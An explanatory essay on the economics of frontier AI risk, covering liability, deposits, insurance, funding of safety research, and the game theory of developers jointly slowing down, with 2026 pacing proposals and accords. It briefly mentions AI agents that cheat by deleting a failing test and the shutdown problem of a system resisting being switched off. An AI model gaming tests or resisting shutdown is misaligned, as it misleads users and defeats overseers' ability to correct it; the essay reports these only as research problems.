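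Suppose a fault gives the $500 billion developer a 0.01% chance each year of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe, and a 1% chance of causing a $100 million accident that reveals the same fault. The developer ignores $4.5 trillion of the catastrophe's damage, an expected $450 million a year. To offset this, a court would have to add $45 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happens, because 1% of $45 billion is $450 million. The developer could pay that, so it would take the whole risk into account, including the risk of extinction if the court put a value on it.

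This works only if warnings are much more common than catastrophes. If the smaller accident were as rare as the catastrophe, the punitive damages would have to be $4.5 trillion, which the developer could not pay. The court also has to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, though liability was supposed to make such estimates unnecessary. Punitive damages of $45 billion would also be 450 times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional.

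A developer might also learn to prevent the accidents that attract punishment without making a catastrophe less likely. Chen and Hua reach a related conclusion in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, which models products such as self-driving cars that can cause both ordinary accidents and harm too large for full liability to be practical. In their model, making companies pay more for ordinary accidents than the harm those accidents cause can improve welfare, because it discourages companies from giving the AI too much autonomy. If research reduces the AI's risks in general, a well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of both autonomy and research.

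The result changes when companies can direct research specifically at the extreme risk. No liability rule is then fully efficient, and Chen and Hua find that regulation limiting that risk can do better. A company that pays only for ordinary accidents gains little from research that reduces only the extreme risk.

### Deposits and shared liability

A government could instead collect the money before release. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) proposes that developers put money into a catastrophe bond or an escrow account controlled by an independent party. A developer that released a system without independent safety certification would forfeit the money, even if the system did no harm.

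Tan's model has two developers. Suppose a release costs 10 and has an 80% chance of working. If it works, the first developer to release wins a prize and the other gets nothing. If it fails, both developers lose 100. As in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, holding back doesn't protect a developer from a rival's disaster, so each developer ignores the possible loss and releases whenever 80% of the prize exceeds 10.

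| What the developer takes into account | Smallest prize for which it releases |
|---|---|
| Racing, no deposit | 12.5 |
| Racing, with a deposit of 50 | 25 |
| Its own loss, with no rival to fear | 37.5 |
| Both developers' losses | 62.5 |
| Racing, with a deposit of 200 | 62.5 |

The deposit has to be twice what each developer would lose, because the developer ignores both its own loss and its rival's. But in Tan's formula, the developer forfeits the deposit only when the system fails. If a developer always forfeits it for releasing an uncertified system, as in the proposal itself, a deposit of 40 is enough in this example.

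Nobody could post even the smaller sum for a worldwide catastrophe. Tan accepts this and recommends deposits mainly against severe but survivable disasters, where even a partial deposit makes a developer wait for a larger prize. He also warns that a leading developer may willingly forfeit the deposit if winning would bring it lasting dominance. Someone must also decide which systems deserve a certificate, so the deposit works as a safety standard with a very large fine.

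Governments could require developers to hold a minimum amount of capital. Trout objects that this would push weaker companies closer to bankruptcy, and financial distress tends to make companies less careful. A capital requirement would also do nothing to slow a race.

A proposal in Lawfare would make all frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them cannot pay for. Five developers with $500 billion each could cover half of a $5 trillion harm, while one alone could cover only a tenth. The careless developer would still lose only its own $500 billion, but its rivals would have $2 trillion at stake and so a strong reason to watch it. It is uncertain how well they would do so. Trout points out that US nuclear operators have shared liability in a similar way since 1975 but did not set up an effective body to police one another until after the Three Mile Island accident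 in 1979.

### When insurers make companies safer

Compulsory insurance makes a company pay every year for the risk of causing more damage than it could ever cover. Suppose a start-up with $1 billion in assets has a 1% yearly chance of causing $20 billion of damage. Halving that chance is worth $100 million a year to society but only $5 million to the start-up, which can lose no more than its assets. If the law requires full insurance and the insurer charges the expected loss, halving the risk cuts the start-up's premium from $200 million to $100 million, so its incentive to reduce the risk matches the benefit to society.

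The insurer must be able to see a developer's precautions and lower the premium for them. Otherwise insurance creates moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else bears the loss. Insurance also adds little to what the largest developers could pay. A developer with $500 billion in assets could pay for 10% of a $5 trillion harm, and $20 billion of cover would raise that to 10.4%.

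Trout therefore asks when insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. Insurers can contribute most where a company already has weak incentives to prevent harm, as with rare disasters that hurt outsiders. Their success also depends on several other conditions, which frontier AI only partly meets.

| Condition | Why it matters | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A few large customers | Close inspection is worth the insurer's time | Yes |
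| A specialised insurer, or a mutual that its customers own | It has more expertise, and its customers share the gains from safety | Not for catastrophes |
| Clear, strict liability | The insurer saves money by preventing harm, not by winning lawsuits | Mostly not |
| A risk that changes slowly | The insurer can work out which precautions pay | No |
| Harm that appears soon after its cause | Premiums can respond to careless behaviour | Sometimes |

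When liability depends on proving fault, an insurer can save money by hiding the evidence. Some cyber insurers, for example, have helped clients hire lawyers who keep damaging information out of court. Insurance also works poorly when claims arrive long after the exposure that caused them. This is why insurers did so badly with asbestos, where people exposed in the 1950s and 1960s sued decades later.

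Evidence from pollution fits this account. Insurance seems to have reduced large spills and leaks from storage tanks, but it had little benefit for small, frequent pollution and sometimes made things worse. Trout also reviews how well insurers have priced four kinds of catastrophe.

| Risk | Record |
|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Premiums implied one serious accident every 400 reactor-years, while a US government study estimated one every 20,000. Later experience was closer to the insurers' figure. |
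| Cyberattacks | Insurers stayed profitable in 2017 despite the NotPetya attack, which cost them $3 billion, but their policies exclude many catastrophes. |
| Pandemics | Life insurers had planned for one and coped with Covid-19. Insurers covering interrupted business had not, and lost heavily. |
| Terrorism | Before September 2001, US insurers usually included it at no extra charge. The attacks then cost them $32.5 billion. |

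Insurers priced these risks fairly well when they had thought about them in advance, and badly otherwise. This suggests that they could price AI disasters experts have already described better than ones nobody has imagined.

Pricing a risk well doesn't prevent accidents, however. Three Mile Island had liability insurance when its reactor partly melted down. Afterwards, nuclear operators created a body that inspects plants and a mutual insurer that uses the inspection results to set premiums, and safety improved substantially. The improvement wasn't due to insurance alone, because federal regulators could also revoke an operator's licence.

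Trout proposes a similar arrangement for AI. A few frontier developers would each have to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and could not buy it from their own subsidiaries. That minimum is 0.04% of a $5 trillion harm, so any benefit would come mainly from the insurer's inspections and conditions. The insurer might also fund research for all its members.

### Why insurers are excluding AI

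In 2025 a growing number of insurers wrote AI exclusions into their policies. That November, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Many older policies never mention AI, so they may cover ordinary mistakes such as false information from a chatbot, but they almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure, nuclear harm and acts resembling war.

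These exclusions are weak evidence that insurers expect a catastrophe. An insurer that set its premiums before AI agents existed has good reason to exclude even a small AI risk from its old policies and sell cover for it separately. Insurers treated cyberattacks in much the same way. Some insurers, including Munich Re and several start-ups, already sell policies for small and medium-sized AI failures.

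The exclusions show that voluntary insurance will not make developers pay for the worst risks. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, and that hardly any would offer much more than $500 million. Insurers charge extra when they cannot estimate a risk, so a 10% premium doesn't mean they see a 10% chance of disaster. To get $2 billion of cover, a government would probably have to make insurers pool their money or persuade developers to form a mutual insurer.

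### When nobody can prove the cause

A developer with plenty of money can still escape liability if nobody can prove that it caused the harm. In US civil cases, a victim generally has to show that the developer more likely than not caused it.

Suppose a model helps criminals attack hospitals and raises their chance of success from 60% to 90%. Of every 90 successful attacks, 60 would have succeeded without the model and 30 succeeded because of it. Any given attack would probably have succeeded anyway, so every victim would lose in court and the developer would pay nothing. If the chance of success without the model were 40%, 50 of the 90 attacks would have succeeded because of it. Every victim could then win, and the developer would pay for all 90.

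Victims may not know which model the criminals used. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers who cannot pay from those who are never identified. They note that both expect to pay for only part of the harm and may therefore take too little care. If victims can trace a $50 billion harm to its developer only one time in five, the developer expects to pay only $10 billion on average. A court could correct this by awarding five times the damage whenever a victim succeeds. A developer worth $500 billion could pay $250 billion for that harm, but for a $200 billion harm it would owe $1 trillion and become judgment-proof.

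Strict liability still depends on tracing harm to its cause. The Future of Life Institute's bill would free victims from having to prove negligence or a defect, but it covers only harm that a frontier model caused. Tracing the cause is especially hard when criminals have modified a downloaded model, when many companies' agents interact, or when the harm is too spread out for anyone to sue.

Better records would help, such as logs of what an agent did and on whose instructions, but developers often design those records themselves. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, points out that developers of medical AI can shape the record their later liability depends on. A law could specify which records developers must keep, but a regulator would again have to know in advance what matters.

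Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, concludes that governments or neutral experts urgently need powers to check how developers investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs. In the United States, makers of drugs and medical devices already face both government oversight and lawsuits.

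## Paying for safety research

Liability, taxes and fines make a developer pay for the harm its own systems do, but give it no reason to make anyone else's systems safer. Suppose five developers each pay a tax equal to the harm they cause. One of them could spend $30 million to discover a safeguard that would cut the expected harm from each developer's systems by $20 million. The discovery is worth $100 million to society but would save the developer only $20 million in tax, so the developer doesn't look for it, even though the tax is set correctly.

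The developer would have trouble selling the safeguard to the other four, because buyers can't judge a method without seeing how it works, and once they have seen it they may be able to copy it without paying. A sale would also leave out any developer that won't pay, possibly the most careless one.

Paying for safety research doesn't remove the need for penalties, because developers still have to adopt what researchers discover. If a published safeguard costs $5 million to run and protects only outsiders, a developer will ignore it unless a tax or rule gives it a reason to adopt it. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) propose combining the two approaches by treating the means of checking AI agents' work as a public good and holding companies liable for the risks of using agents that nobody has checked.

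There is also a political argument for payment. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) argues that American politicians reject penalties because they seem to hold back only American companies, whereas a tax incentive can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. The paper says that AI laboratories invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. That ratio doesn't prove that safety research is underfunded, since nobody knows what the right ratio is. Paying developers also makes taxpayers cover the cost of reducing a danger that the developers create.

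### Who chooses the research

The ways of paying differ mainly in who picks the projects and who loses money when one fails.

| Instrument | Who chooses the research | Who pays for failures | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants and government institutes | Officials and expert reviewers | Taxpayers | Early research with nothing to sell |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors | Research that governments overlook |
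| Tax credits | Developers | Developers and taxpayers | Work that is already close to profitable |
| Prizes and purchase commitments | Researchers, towards a goal the funder sets | Researchers | Results that a judge can check |
| Joint research | The developers taking part | The same developers | Problems they all have |
| Compulsory insurance pools | The insurer | Its members | Preventing the losses it covers |

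The UK's Alignment Project is an example of the first. It started in July 2025 with just over £15 million, and its first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, according to the AI Security Institute's page *The Alignment Project*. The average award was about £450,000. The funders include Canadian and Australian government bodies, charities, and competing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Applications are closed, and the institute says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

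In October 2026 the UK government announced much larger sums, mostly for other purposes. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) puts the package at around £600 million, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens. The AI Security Institute will get an extra £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute also tests models before release, so probably only part of this will pay for research that others can use. One advantage of the biological work over alignment research is that a countermeasure protects people no matter whose model a criminal used or how careful its developer was.

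A charity made one of the largest single grants. In July 2026 Resolution, a non-profit founded the month before, announced $160 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, *Resolution lands $160M commitment*, 2026). This is more than four times the Alignment Project's whole first round. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs (Resolution, *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). Donors can give weight to foreigners and future generations, whom a national government may neglect. But relying heavily on one donor's judgement is risky, and Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now.

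### Credits, prizes and shared funds

A tax credit can fund research without officials having to pick projects. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a 25% credit in its *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025). To qualify, a developer would have to spend more on security research than it did the year before, publish its findings (with sensitive details removed) and maintain a published policy for managing risks as its models improve.

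A 25% credit would not have been enough to fund the $30 million of research in the earlier example, because the developer would still pay $22.5 million for something worth $10 million to it. The credit would have to cover more than two thirds of the cost. A 25% credit would be enough for a project that costs $30 million and brings in $25 million, but if publication helps rivals catch up and cuts those earnings to $20 million, the developer will not fund it. The credit therefore works best for research that was already nearly profitable, and the requirement to publish makes it less attractive.

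Because prizes pay only for success, an attempt that costs $30 million and has a one in five chance of working needs a prize of at least $150 million, and more if several teams are competing. The sums so far have been much smaller. Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards* records a $75,000 grant for a contest on the shutdown problem, the concern that a system pursuing a goal may have reason to resist being switched off. Prizes also need a judge who can recognise success, and researchers don't agree on what would count as aligning a powerful AI system.

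Under a purchase commitment, a government promises in advance to buy a product that meets its specification. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* recommends using government purchasing, along with tax credits, to reward safety while there is little support for regulation. A government could, for example, pay more for agents that pass hidden tests. This would encourage developers to make safer products, but it would not encourage them to share their methods with competitors.

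Developers can also share the cost of research. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, writing in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that no single organisation can ensure that very advanced AI is safe. US competition law may allow such cost-sharing. According to Gan, the Justice Department weighs the benefits of a qualifying research venture against any harm to competition, instead of treating it as automatically illegal. But developers who pay only for their own benefit will spend too little, as the five in the earlier example did.

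*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a larger voluntary fund to speed up safety research. Developers would finance it out of what they stand to gain from the race. Because joining is voluntary, each developer would still be tempted to let the others pay.

Compulsory insurance would remove that temptation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites insurers in other industries that have paid for safety research, and a mutual insurer covering all the frontier developers would save money no matter which member the research protected. But the size of the policies would limit the savings. If five members each had $2 billion of cover, and research cut each member's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, expected claims would fall by $10 million a year. If each catastrophe did $5 trillion of damage, the same research would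 be worth $25 billion a year to society.

### How a subsidy goes wrong

Subsidies often pay for work that would have happened anyway. Suppose a developer spent $100 million on safety research last year and plans to spend $110 million this year. A 25% tax credit on all of its spending would cost taxpayers $27.5 million and fund nothing new. A credit on only the increase would waste just $2.5 million, but it is a weaker incentive because each extra dollar spent this year earns the developer 25 cents of credit and raises next year's baseline, which can reduce next year's credit by 25 cents.

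Grant-makers also have difficulty telling which research would happen without their money. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page describes a Challenge Fund that pays £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". Applicants know much better than officials whether their project meets this condition, and all of them have a reason to say it does.

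A broad definition of safety makes this worse. ARI lists eight kinds of research that would qualify for its credit, including data privacy and developing risk management practices. A developer might therefore claim the credit for writing the safety framework that California law already requires.

New money can also move researchers around without adding many. Resolution recruited its founding team from Timaeus, another alignment research group, and from the AI Security Institute's alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project. It hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. The grant increases total safety research if these people get more done with better funding, or if their old employers can replace them. If experienced researchers are scarce, part of the money will go to higher salaries for work they were already doing. Funding the training of new researchers takes longer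 to show results but avoids some of this problem.

Successful safety research can lose part of its effect if it also makes AI more capable or if developers respond by going faster. In Gan's model, the faster race cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk. Fudenberg and Koh find that companies can still end up racing even if safety advances almost as quickly as a company developing at full speed.

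### When cheaper computing power backfires

Funders often give computing power instead of cash. The Alignment Project offers it to researchers, and Reuters reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will give the UK's biosecurity initiative up to £200 million of credits for using their models. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines what happens when competing developers get computing power more cheaply and can use it for either safety or performance.

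In their model, better performance raises a developer's chance of winning the race, and a disaster costs everyone. A developer's performance p and safety s are

p = B × Xₚᵝ

s = A × Xₛᵅ ÷ pᶿ

where Xₚ and Xₛ are the computing power it spends on each, A and B measure how productive it is, and α and β measure how quickly more computing power pays off. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. Safety is expressed as odds, so s = 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance that the developer does not cause a disaster.

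If a developer doubles its spending on both, its odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by 2 to the power α − θβ. The table starts from a 90% chance of avoiding disaster and sets α and β to one half.

| θ | Change in the odds of avoiding disaster | New chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% better | 91.5% |
| 1 | None | 90% |
| 1.5 | 16% worse | 88.3% |

Jensen and colleagues find that the same threshold applies when identical developers compete. Cheaper computing power makes a disaster less likely if θ is below α/β, and more likely if θ is above it. In the second case, a government would improve safety by making computing power more expensive. There is little evidence about which case holds. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that helpful and harmless language models improve with size at similar rates, but that finding is a poor guide to agents that can break into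 other companies' servers.

The results are different if only one developer gets the subsidy. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely, while a very large one can make it as unlikely as the government wants, because rivals can no longer compete and the recipient can concentrate on safety. This assumes the recipient wants only to win. If it also values having powerful AI sooner, it may keep pushing for performance after its rivals have dropped out. A very large subsidy would also create something close to a monopoly.

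The best recipient of a moderate subsidy depends partly on how much harder performance makes safety. If it makes safety much harder, helping the leader is usually better than helping the follower, because a closer race leads both to cut corners. If it makes safety harder still, it is best to subsidise neither. If it makes safety only slightly harder and either developer could cause a disaster, helping the follower can be better, because a follower that falls too far behind cuts corners to catch up.

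Subsidising the more cautious developer is often not the safer choice. If that developer is cautious because it believes safety is hard to achieve, subsidising it is reliably better only when its rival is far more complacent and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If it is cautious because it expects to lose more from a disaster, subsidising its less cautious rival is often better, since the cautious developer will not cut its safety work much anyway.

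Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model numerically, mostly for two developers, and did not prove them in general. The developers in the model care about safety only because a disaster would make them lose the prize and harm them. Jensen and colleagues point out that an organisation that cared purely about safety would behave differently. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see some merit in a public AI project of that kind, which could also encourage private competitors to be more cautious, according to UChicago Harris.

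The model gives a reason not to subsidise computing power that developers can use however they like. Paying for a particular published result is less risky, although a developer that receives the money may still move some of its own budget from safety to performance.

### A test for what to fund

Safety research most deserves public money when it is useful to the developer's rivals, is unprofitable for the developer, and does little to make AI more capable. If rivals can't use it, the developer already gets most of the private benefit. If it is profitable, the developer will do it without a subsidy. If it makes AI much more capable, a subsidy may speed up the AI race. The table applies this test to three current lines of research.

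| Research | Useful to rivals? | Unprofitable to its maker? | Of little use for capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping agents from cheating their users | Yes | No | No |
| Proving that software meets a specification | Yes | Partly | No |
| Alignment theory | Yes, if published | Mostly | Mostly |

Research that stops AI agents from cheating, for example by deleting a failing test instead of fixing the program, also makes them more capable. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, expects businesses and governments to care more about safety than consumers do, so developers with business or government customers have a commercial reason to do this research. Public money would do more good if it were spent on independent tests that show buyers which agents cheat.

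Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that software does what its specification says. The UK's research agency ARIA pays for work on it through its Safeguarded AI programme, described in ARIA's *Funded projects*. Any developer could use the resulting tools, but so could companies that already pay for verified chips and aircraft software. Automatic proof-checking is also valuable for training AI models in mathematics and programming, because it can check whether their answers are right. A funder worried about speeding up the race should therefore spend less on better proof tools and more on writing specifications, which few companies would pay for if everybody could use them. One example is a precise statement of what an agent must never do to a power grid.

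Alignment theory comes closest to passing the test. Resolution wants either to make alignment more certain or to find out why it is hard, and findings about why it is hard pass especially well. A proof that a popular training method cannot guarantee honesty would help every developer, would be almost impossible to sell and would do little to make models more capable. A theory of how training shapes a system is riskier, because developers could use it to train stronger systems. Resolution is also investing heavily in automating its own research, and a tool that automates alignment research might automate capability research too. A funder could require Resolution to publish its theorems but review such tools before releasing them.

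## Getting rival developers and states to hold back together

Safety research takes time to apply, and a developer that stops to apply it may fall behind one that doesn't. In 2026, developers and officials therefore discussed how all the leading companies could slow down together. But a promise to slow down doesn't change what each company can gain by going ahead.

Suppose two developers have promised each other to hold back. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to one of them, and the values are the same for the other.

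| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Go ahead | 4 | 1 |

If the rival keeps its promise to hold back, the developer gets 4 by breaking its own promise and 3 by keeping it. If the rival breaks its promise, the developer gets 1 by breaking its own and 0 by keeping it. Each developer does better by breaking its promise whatever the other does, so both break their promises and get 1 each, although both would prefer 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the earlier case of five developers who each wanted the others to pay for research.

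Now suppose the developers are more afraid of a disaster, so that going ahead alone is worth less to them than holding back together.

| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Go ahead | 3 | 1 |

Here each developer wants to match its rival, whether the rival holds back or goes ahead. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Both developers can still end up with a payoff of 1, but only because neither trusts the other.

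The two games need different remedies. In the assurance game, each developer only needs to see that the other is holding back. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that sees this still does better by going ahead, which would be worth 4. A penalty of more than 1 for going ahead works there because it makes holding back better whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only one violation in five, the penalty has to be more than 5.

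Repeated dealings can replace a formal penalty. Suppose the first table shows what a developer gets each month, and that each developer will permanently stop holding back once it catches the other cheating. A developer that cheats gets 4 a month until it is caught and 1 a month afterwards, while keeping the promise would get it 3 a month. If there is a 90% chance each month that the race will continue, cheating leaves a developer worse off on average as long as it is caught within ten months. If the chance is only 70%, it has to be caught within three.

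A rule can also be designed to take effect only once enough developers have joined, so that nobody risks being the only one to hold back. In the assurance game, removing that risk is enough to get developers to hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, developers are willing to sign such a rule because each gets a payoff of 3 if all hold back and 1 if none do. But each would still gain by breaking the rule once it is in force, so it also needs inspections and penalties.

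It is hard to tell which game real developers are playing. Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, but that fits both games, since both developers prefer joint restraint to a race in either one. The games differ in what a developer would do after its rivals had stopped, and no frontier developer has been in that position.

### Five conditions that favour cooperation

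Askell, Brundage and Hadfield gave an early account of this problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while all three were at OpenAI. They argued that drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market first, don't compete by skipping safety work because regulation, liability and customers make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products. They expected these pressures to be weaker for AI.

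They then asked when a company would choose to cooperate, meaning to keep up an acceptable level of safety work. Let p be the probability it gives to its rival cooperating. It should cooperate if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a is the value of cooperating together, b of cooperating alone, c of being the only one to defect, and d of both defecting. In the assurance game above, these are 4, 0, 3 and 1, so a developer holds back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so. In the prisoner's dilemma, no level of trust is high enough.

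Four of the conditions that Askell and colleagues identify change one of these values. The table applies them to the assurance game.

| Condition | Example of a change | Trust needed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside: cooperating together is worth more | a rises from 4 to 5 | 33% |
| Low exposure: cooperating alone costs less | b rises from 0 to 0.5 | 33% |
| Low advantage: defecting alone gains less | c falls from 3 to 2 | 33% |
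| Shared downside: racing is worse for everyone | d falls from 1 to 0.5 | 33% |

The fifth condition is trust, which a company can build by letting others see what it is doing. Trust on one side tends to encourage trust on the other, and distrust builds the same way.

Askell and colleagues were fairly hopeful about cooperation, partly because companies deal with each other many times and can respond to bad behaviour later. But they noted that if AI advances very quickly, the race is more like a single round, and a company that cheats may win before anyone can respond. This exception looks more important now than it did in 2019. They also admitted that real agreements are vaguer than those in their model, so companies may disagree about whether somebody has broken one.

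### What developers proposed and signed in 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they didn't ask any company to slow down. Automated AI development means AI systems building their successors.

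Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the signers said no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure." This supports the economic diagnosis, because people inside the companies describe the same trap that appears in the economic models. It is weaker evidence of what they would give up to escape, since signing required almost no sacrifice.

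In early September, a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) called on developers to negotiate a joint pacing framework that third parties could verify. A few days later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on its risks can keep up. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, SpaceX and Microsoft backed the call within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. Nvidia sells chips to most of the competing developers, so it has much less to gain from a joint slowdown than they do.

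In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race. The payoff tables obscure this problem because the two developers are equals in them. A limit that keeps developers in their current positions is worth more to the leader than to a follower that hopes to overtake it. Suppose joint restraint would raise the leader's payoff from 3 to 6 but lower the follower's from 3 to 2. Together they would gain 2, but the follower will refuse unless the leader gives it more than 1 in compensation. Even if Amodei is sincere, the terms he proposes may suit Anthropic.

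On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use;
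- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties or penalties, though it leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

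If developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, the accord leaves their incentives almost unchanged. It could do more in an assurance game, but the auditors report to the company's own board, so rivals learn little about whether the company is keeping its word. The government had missed a similar chance to reassure rivals in August. Leading developers accepted a voluntary framework for government reviews of their models, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration did not plan to publish it.

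Other industries have had mixed results with policing themselves. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a US chemical industry programme, with the inspection body that nuclear operators founded after Three Mile Island. The nuclear body has done better, and they suggest this may be because a government regulator backs it and can impose sanctions. The accord has outside auditors but no such regulator, which makes it more like Responsible Care.

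### A law to bind everyone, and a shorter wait for one

Amodei's proposals for legislation became stricter during 2026. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommended mandatory outside testing and a government power to block the release of dangerous models, as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. By November, he also wanted rules for what companies do before release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and limits on how fast frontier AI advances.

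According to Parekh, the testers could block training as well as releases, and the speed limit would make a company wait before using a much more capable model to build the next one. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Unlike the accord, this plan has a common rule, inspectors and a penalty that a large company would notice.

The proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, during which it won't use a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, but can still use it for safety and security work. The company has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh reports that Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

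Anthropic is asking for a rule that would make it wait four to six times as long as it will wait alone. A company would do this if it valued caution but feared falling behind its rivals, so the difference between the two waits is some of the best evidence that misalignment is a market failure. However, a purely selfish leading developer might ask for the same rule if it expected the rule to hurt its rivals more.

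The steps also show that a developer will sometimes slow down alone, so the diagnosis is too strong if it rules that out. Amodei points out that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a real concession. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One day's price is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't think the delay would ruin the company. In Gan's model, restraint by one of three developers produces roughly a quarter of the benefit of a common rule.

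Amodei has a more hopeful theory, called the "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The practice thus has a private benefit, attracting staff, as well as a public one. This probably works best for practices that recruits can see and that don't make a company fall behind. Amodei concedes that staying in the lead, which gives a company more influence over the others, also speeds up the whole field.

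Congress may not agree to any of this. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, as Parekh notes, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Agreeing on what to limit

Limiting the pace of frontier AI development requires a way to measure how capable a model is. OpenAI has a new measure for this called perplexity, and Amodei gives the company credit for it, according to Parekh.

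Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. A shared measure would help in both games, because companies can't check for or punish a violation they can't define.

No single measure is likely to capture everything that matters. For example, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text. The choice of measure could also decide which company has to stop first, so each company has a reason to prefer a measure that makes its own models look less advanced.

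In an experiment reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups of players contribute money to avoid a catastrophe. When the players knew exactly how much they had to contribute, they faced a coordination problem, and most groups succeeded. When the required amount was uncertain, they faced a prisoner's dilemma again, and cooperation collapsed. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be reduced cooperation much less.

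Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be to become catastrophic, so developers' situation is closer to that of the players who failed. An agreed limit can give companies a definite line to watch if they penalize crossing it, though it doesn't remove that uncertainty.

### Commitments that changed because of rivals

Developers have already loosened safety commitments, citing competition. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training stronger models if its safety measures could not keep up. The third version, from February 2026, dropped this promise and separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

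OpenAI had already allowed for a similar change in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which lets it relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

These changes are stronger evidence than a signed letter, because weakening a famous promise damages a company's reputation. They fit the prediction that unilateral pledges fail under competition, but they don't prove that competition was the only cause, since a company that simply wanted to move faster would also have reason to blame its rivals.

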